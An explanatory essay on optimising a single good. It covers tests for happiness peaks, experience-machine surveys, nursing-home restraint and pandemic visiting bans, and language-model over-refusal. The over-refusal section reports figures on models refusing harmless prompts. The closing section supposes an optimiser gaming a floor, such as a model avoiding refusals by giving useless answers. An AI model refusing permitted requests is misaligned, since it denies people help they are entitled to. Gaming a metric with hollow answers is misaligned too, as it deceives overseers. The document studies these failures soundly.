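A peak in income would not prove that happiness has a turning point, and the peak itself needs a proper test. Researchers often fit a quadratic curve, y = ax + bx², and if b is clearly negative, they conclude that y peaks. Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Two-lines* that this is not a valid test, because a quadratic has to bend back eventually, even when the data only level off. In his later article *Two Lines*, he warns that in some situations the method finds a false peak every time.

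The earlier levelling-off curve, 100x/(100 + x), shows how this happens. It never falls. Suppose someone observes it at x = 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and fits a quadratic to the ten points.

| x | Actual value | Value on the fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 657 | 86.8 | 93.1 (its peak) |
| 900 | 90.0 | 82.6 |

The fitted curve peaks at 657 and then falls by more than 10 points, although the actual value is still rising. A government that trusted the curve would set an upper bound that didn't protect anyone.

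Simonsohn instead suggests fitting two straight lines, one for low values of x and one for high values, and checking whether the second slopes downwards. In an early version on the website Data Colada, researchers first fit the quadratic and use its peak as the dividing point. In this example the second line would cover x = 700, 800 and 900, where the values are 87.5, 88.9 and 90. That line slopes upwards, so there is no evidence of a turning point.

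Oishi, Diener and Lucas used a different test on the World Values Survey. They fitted a straight line relating satisfaction to each outcome, then checked whether people who answered 10 fell below it. Levelling off would also put them below the line, but the averages themselves fall. Men's income drops by 0.70 of a step between ratings of 9 and 10, about 15 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a realistic explanation. They fitted quadratics to the German and British studies in the same article, which followed people's salaries for years. A significant quadratic term doesn't establish the drop in salaries they describe among the happiest people, and fitting a second line would be a better check.

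Because Oishi and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over three or four years, they could check whether only people who always chose the highest number had lower salaries. Others did too, so the result probably isn't just due to a habit of answering 10.

A two-lines test can find a turning point only if there are data on both sides. A survey with thousands of people who answer 9 or 10 can show whether those who answer 10 earn less or have fewer friends, but not what would happen if everyone answered 10, or how people would live with feelings far stronger than any on record.

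### The experience machine

Where there are no data, philosophers have used thought experiments. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to spend their lives plugged in. Many philosophers have taken this refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, because it suggests that people care about more than how their lives feel.

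Most people refuse to plug in when they read Nozick's version of the experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality. In a 2018 survey by Hindriks and Douven, which used a shorter version, 71% did, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

But some of those who refused were not answering Nozick's question. About a third of the students who chose reality in Weijers' survey gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others may have preferred reality only because they were already in it, which would be status quo bias. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this with a version of the reversal test. He told students they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they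 wanted to leave. The table combines his results with those of later surveys.

| Scenario | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life is a maximum security prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life is that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
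| A stranger chooses, and life in the machine is much more enjoyable (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
| A stranger chooses, and both lives are equally enjoyable (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

If contact with reality mattered most to people, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave De Brigard's machine for Monaco, but only half did. However, his groups were so small that a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Rowland (2017) also points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard reversed status quo bias rather than removing it, because the machine was now the life people were used to.

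Weijers tried to make the choice neutral. His participants read about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. They had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Fifty-five percent chose the machine.

The share of the shift that came from status quo bias is still in dispute. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that this bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, but his later figures make it look less important. In his 2018 slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, he attributed 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the neutral one to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

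Some of what looks like status quo bias may be attachment to particular people. Weijers asked 140 Americans about an offer of a permanent place in a machine that only one person could use, and 42% thought they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% thought they should accept, even though they would meet only imitations of the people they loved. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept the first offer, but Weijers tested many predictors without correcting for the chance of a false result. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to status quo bias, along with people's dislike of risk.

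Rowland noticed that someone could value reality and still recommend the machine to Boris, because life in it was so much more enjoyable. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose real life. A consistent hedonist should have been indifferent, so a group of hedonists would have split about evenly. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

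A simple formula fits both results. Suppose the value of a life is its pleasure plus a bonus, r, for being real. When pleasure is equal, any positive r makes the real life better, so Rowland's survey shows that most people give reality some value, but not how much. When the machine offers much more pleasure, as in Weijers' version, people choose it if the extra pleasure exceeds r. In this formula more pleasure always adds value, so even if everyone refused to plug in, that would not show that happiness becomes harmful past some point.

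The surveys also provide no evidence about faulty reports, because Nozick stipulated that the feelings in the machine are real. Participants reject the loss of other things, which a floor could protect. Their judgements also depend on what they would give up, as De Brigard's prison version shows. All of these results are opinions about imaginary lives, and people in 1800 might have had equally firm opinions about living to 90.

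### A life with little pain or anxiety

Habib and colleagues (*British Journal of Anaesthesia*, 2019) described a 66-year-old woman in Scotland. She had come to her doctors' attention because she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

The researchers traced her condition to her genes. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She had a common variant that makes the enzyme less active, and she was missing a piece of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide.

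She had worked, married and raised children, and had reached her sixties without knowing that there was anything unusual about her. This suggests that people don't need ordinary amounts of worry and pain to function. Unlike the woman with the thalamic electrode, she hadn't become passive or compulsive. She may have had nothing to crave because her low anxiety was lifelong and stable, while an electrode can change someone's mood within seconds.

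Her condition did cause harm. She often burned or cut herself without noticing, and she had little warning that her hip was badly damaged. She also reported frequent memory lapses. The injuries happened because she lacked the information that pain provides, not because of her good mood.

A single case can show that such a life is possible, but not how such lives usually turn out. Other people with the same mutation might have died young in accidents before any researcher met them. She also lived among people who worried normally and could warn her of danger. And because a lack of pain and anxiety is not the same as intense pleasure, her case is evidence about removing the bottom of the range of feelings, which Pearce wants to do, but much weaker evidence about extending the top. An upper bound on happiness would have been the wrong remedy even for the harm she suffered. A device that warned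 her when her hand was on a hot stove would have helped her more, without making her less cheerful.

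## When more safety becomes confinement

Many gains in safety, such as a warning about a hot stove, deprive no one of anything. Injuries, unlike pleasure, have a fixed limit at zero, so these gains eventually stop. Most people already get through most days unhurt, and this does them no harm, so zero is within the tested range for individuals.

Removing the last risks can require people to give up too much. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 serious injuries a year, all outdoors. Better street lighting and road repairs would prevent 60 of them without stopping anybody from doing anything. Closing the lake would prevent another 5 but take away 50,000 hours of swimming, or 10,000 hours for each injury prevented. Keeping everybody indoors would prevent the other 35. If residents now spend an average of two hours a day each outside, they would lose about 7.3 million hours a year, or more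 than 200,000 for each injury prevented.

A system that minimized only the number of injuries would take all three steps. Its objective leaves out freedom, company and activity, so by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem it would keep reducing them as long as that prevented more injuries.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is an early statement of this fear. Robots arrive in a small town with orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer free help, take over people's jobs, and forbid anything that might injure someone. People who resist undergo brain surgery and live contentedly under the robots' care, so the story involves wireheading as well as confinement. Williamson later traced the story partly to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was terrified of her surroundings and kept him in a crib for too long.

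### Restraint in nursing homes

Nursing home staff often confine residents to protect them, using belts, bed rails and chairs with a fixed table. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites studies that found restraints in use on 49% to 61% of psychogeriatric residents in Dutch homes. A 2004 study found that the purpose in 80% of cases was to prevent falls and the injuries they cause.

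*Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* describes a survey of 30 German homes with about 2,400 residents, 26% of whom were restrained. The share was 4% in one home and 59% in another. Some homes probably had frailer residents, but such a wide range suggests that local habits matter too.

The restraints may not even prevent falls. *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs* concludes that current evidence doesn't support using them for this purpose and raises doubts about their safety. Observational studies have linked restraint to serious injuries, deaths, reduced mobility and lower well-being. These links alone are weak evidence, because staff tend to restrain people who walk badly or are confused, who would probably fall more often anyway. In 1996 Capezuti and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying residents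 whom staff were likely to restrain, and found that restraint was not associated with a lower risk of falls or injuries even in this group.

If restraint prevented many falls, residents should fall more often when staff use it less. This is difficult to test because it has been hard to get staff to use it less. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of studies from several countries, found that most programmes to reduce restraint consisted of staff training and that their effectiveness was inconclusive. We can't learn how reducing restraint affects falls from programmes that may not have reduced it. The review does report that homes can manage without restraints if they adapt care to each resident and use aids such as electronic alerts. The case against restraint therefore rests mainly on the lack of a demonstrated benefit, which is a good reason not to tie people to chairs but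 doesn't prove that releasing them is harmless.

An upper bound on safety would not have helped residents who lost their freedom without becoming safer. In these cases, staff took precaution too far, using it as a stand-in for safety. Relatives and inspectors can see a restraint belt, but no one can observe whether it prevented a fall.

### Visiting bans in the pandemic

The reason for keeping visitors out of nursing homes in 2020 was much stronger. According to *Intended and Unintended Effects of Nursing Home Isolation Measures*, COVID-19 had killed more than 150,000 residents of American nursing homes by March 2022. They accounted for nearly 20% of the country's COVID-19 deaths, although less than 1% of the population lives in these homes.

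Between June 2020 and January 2021, 17 US states began to let designated relatives or friends back into nursing homes under controlled conditions. Because the states acted at different times, Konetzka, Ghazali and Qi (2023) were able to use difference-in-differences in *Effects of Essential Caregiver Policies on COVID-19 and Non-COVID-19 Deaths*. This method compares the change in death rates where a policy has begun with the change over the same period where it hasn't.

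| Cause of death | Fewer deaths per 1,000 residents in two weeks | Reduction relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.42 | 17% |
| Other causes | 0.44 | 8% |
| All causes | 0.86 | 11% |

If the effect had lasted a year, it would have prevented about 22 deaths per 1,000 residents. It came mainly from states that made the policy mandatory or attached no restrictions to it, as one would expect if the visits themselves helped. The researchers credit both the companionship and the extra care that relatives provide.

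The fall in COVID-19 deaths is surprising, because visitors can bring the virus in. In a longer version of the study, *Effects of essential caregiver policies on COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 deaths*, Qi, Ghazali and Konetzka (2024) found that COVID-19 deaths fell in homes with lower quality or fewer staff, where extra help might matter most. That could explain the fall, but deaths from other causes fell in the better homes, which doesn't fit that explanation so well. The method removes lasting differences between states, but it can't fully remove the effects of other changes a state made at the same time, such as changes to testing.

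*Nursing Home Visitor Policy and COVID-19 Infection Rates* (Xu, Bowblis and colleagues, 2025) followed 677 nursing homes in Ohio for nine weeks from November 2020, when infections were rising fast in the surrounding communities. In any given week, between 226 and 327 homes allowed visitors. These homes might have been safer to begin with, so the researchers weighted the data to make the two groups more alike. The odds of a new infection were 8% lower in homes that allowed visitors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 22% lower to 8% higher, so there may have been no difference.

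Bowblis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting of Federal Visitation Restrictions and COVID-19 Infections in Nursing Homes*, found no significant rise in infections after the federal restriction ended in September 2020. But homes could still turn visitors away, and those at greatest risk may have done so. *Lifting Federal Visitation Restriction and COVID-19 Infections*, the journal version, recommends restricting visits this way only in extreme circumstances.

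An opinion article in The Hill reports that the working paper on isolation measures found they slowed the spread of COVID-19, but that the homes with the strictest isolation had far more deaths from other causes in 2021 and early 2022. These findings are provisional. *State social distancing restrictions and nursing home outcomes* reports a similar pattern for rules that covered more than visits. Among homes with at least one death from another cause, stricter state rules were associated with 15% more such deaths. But the link disappeared when the researchers used each state's exact rank instead of grouping states.

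If isolation prevents some deaths and causes others, counting all deaths would be better than counting only COVID-19 deaths, but it still wouldn't measure loneliness. Evidence about residents' mood is mixed. *Consequences of contact restrictions for long-term care residents* covers 62 studies, 12 of which could compare depressive symptoms with pre-pandemic data. Eleven found an increase, but mostly in the first months. *The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents* includes two studies that followed residents through the first lockdown and found little or no change. In *Psychosocial changes during COVID-19 lockdown on nursing home residents*, a study of 301 residents of three Spanish homes, depression was lower during lockdown than at its beginning and end.

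Residents faced a deadly virus and overworked staff as well as the loss of visitors, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in mood the bans caused. Gerritsen, Backhaus and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Visitation Guidelines During COVID-19 on Well-Being and Daily Life*, surveyed 76 Dutch homes three times and concluded that a general ban was unnecessary and might do more harm than good. Most of these studies cover visits from the summer of 2020 onwards, when homes were better equipped, so they provide little evidence on whether a short ban made sense in the first weeks.

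A proposed American law, the Essential Caregivers Act, would come close to guaranteeing care home residents a minimum of company. As AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes it, each resident could name a caregiver who could visit even if the federal government limited visits in another pandemic. Homes could still shut everyone out for up to 14 days with state approval. The bill would not limit how far homes may reduce infections by other means.

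### The dignity of risk

Most of the people in these studies had someone else decide how much danger they could face. Robert Perske, who ran an Omaha association for children with intellectual disabilities, objected to this after visiting Sweden and Denmark. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of its time, he argued that people with such disabilities should have a fair and prudent share of life's ordinary risks.

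In Stockholm he saw social clubs whose members first had to learn to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. The leaders sometimes took a group to an unfamiliar district and left each member to get home alone by asking strangers for directions and finding the right bus. In a workshop in Örebro, deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman explained that other workers could hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught these men to watch for it.

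Perske had two reasons for wanting people to take such risks. First, a person who never practises crossing a city won't be able to when they have to, so protection now can cause danger later. The second reason is respect. Builders who put special fire escapes on a house only because its residents are disabled treat them as less capable than the family next door. He ended by warning of "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

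The article describes what Perske saw on a study tour and contains no injury figures, so it doesn't show how much danger the freedom added. "Ordinary risk" is also a questionable standard. One 19-year-old in Örebro worked at a punch press that could have crushed his hand, and Perske noted that this risk was normal for the industry. A guard on every press would have been better for all the workers, and his argument doesn't rule that out. He objected to denying people activities they could do as safely as anyone else.

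Disability services still use the idea. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours and Gaventa describe a right to be in risky situations, because people build an identity and a sense of agency by learning from successes and mistakes. Because this right protects choice, it is compatible with any level of safety that leaves people's choices intact.

### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could lead to harm. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, but it would be useless. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026) say in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often causes it. To keep their own model from refusing everything, they mixed harmless prompts into the training and rewarded helpful answers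 to them.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights for both kinds of failure. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
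| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely (−0.03). Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Its refusals made it much less useful without making it safe, just as restraints in a nursing home can confine residents without preventing falls.

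The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a tradeoff between avoiding unsafe answers and answering harmless prompts. Airavata could improve at both, while the best models may have to get worse at one to improve at the other. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful prompts and Falcon to none, but Falcon refused almost 12 times as many harmless ones. If a developer could turn Qwen into Falcon, removing the last few unsafe answers would mean refusing many more harmless prompts. But they are different models with different training, and the gap in unsafe answers is small. The two AI judges that graded the answers also disagreed substantially about which ones were unsafe.

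Comparing the same model under two conditions is more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how several models behave on their own and on the claude.ai website, where every conversation starts with hidden instructions that include safety advice. The tests cover 16 subject areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, alone | Same, on claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, alone | Same, on claude.ai |
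|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the instructions, all four models became safer but refused more harmless requests. The increase in refusals looks small, but whether it is justified depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a million people ask Fable 5.1 about sensitive subjects and one in 1,000 intends harm. The instructions would then prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be easily justified for questions about weapons but excessive for questions about medicines. Someone who is refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, so the loss is much milder than confinement.

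Better models can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe, as Fable 5.1 does on claude.ai compared with the older Fable 5. But progress has not been steady. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier release, calls it important that refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.05% with Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% with Opus 4.5. On some coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. These are the company's own tests. The figures in the table also exclude the effects of the separate filters Anthropic runs around its models, which it says still block some harmless cybersecurity work.

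One of the failures Anthropic describes resembles Perske's concern. When asked about injecting an illegal drug, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. This answer failed the test because its practical detail counted as harmful. Many of the answers that failed this way also discouraged drug use. For someone who will inject anyway, advice on safer injection might prevent an infection or a death, so a model that scored better on the test could leave that person in more danger.

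### A floor under freedom or a bound on safety

Neth's example with two goods shows how the remedies differ if x now stands for safety and y for freedom. The constraint is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true value is still x + y. The table shows what happens when a system scores only safety.

| Rule | Safety (x) | Freedom (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Safety at most 3 | 3 | anything from 0 to 3.58 | 3 to 6.58 |
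| Freedom at least 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Freedom at least 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Freedom at least 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

As with happiness and beauty, the upper bound gives the system no incentive to preserve the other good. The floor at 3 does protect it and comes within 0.06 of the best possible result. Floors at 2 and 4 are clearly worse, but they still guarantee far more than the bound does.

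The floor also leaves room for progress. If better medicine and engineering raise the limit from 20 to 40, safety can rise from 3.58 to 5 with freedom at 3, while the upper bound would hold safety at 3. Similarly, a homeostatic goal with a target above zero for injuries would be absurd, because it would penalise a nursing home for preventing falls with better shoes.

A floor works only if people can name the good that is at risk and check that it is there, for example by counting hours spent without restraint or visits from relatives. A determined optimiser might still meet the floor with as little effort as possible. A home could count a wave through a window as a visit, and a language model could avoid refusing by giving a useless answer. Averages can also hide losses. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but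 16.32% of those about Jewish people. A floor under each group's access to answers would reveal that difference, which a floor under the average might not.

The harder case is a good that nobody has thought to protect. Add company, z, to the example, with

2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24

and a true value of x + y + z. People start with a safety of 2 and have 3 units each of freedom and company. Someone sets a floor under freedom but forgets company.

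| Rule | Safety | Freedom | Company | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| Freedom at least 3 | 3.91 | 3 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Safety at most 3, and the system leaves everything else alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Safety at most 3.5, and the system takes only what it needs, from company | 3.5 | 3 | 2.23 | 8.73 |
| Safety at most 3, and the system changes other things freely | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

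Here the upper bound can do better than the floor, even when it is set somewhat too high, because the system reaches the bound and gains nothing by taking more before it has used up company. But the bound helps only if the system leaves alone what it doesn't need to change, which a small penalty for effort would encourage. Without some such restraint, the bound gives the worst result in the table.

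Nursing home managers know that residents need movement and visitors, so minimum requirements for both would protect residents better than a limit on how safe they can be. But an automated system that searched thousands of new care routines for ways to reduce injuries might take away something residents need that no rule mentions. Its designers could stop rewarding it for reducing injuries further once residents were about as safe as similar people who choose their own risks. Staff could still fit better handrails, but the system would earn no reward for inventing another restriction.
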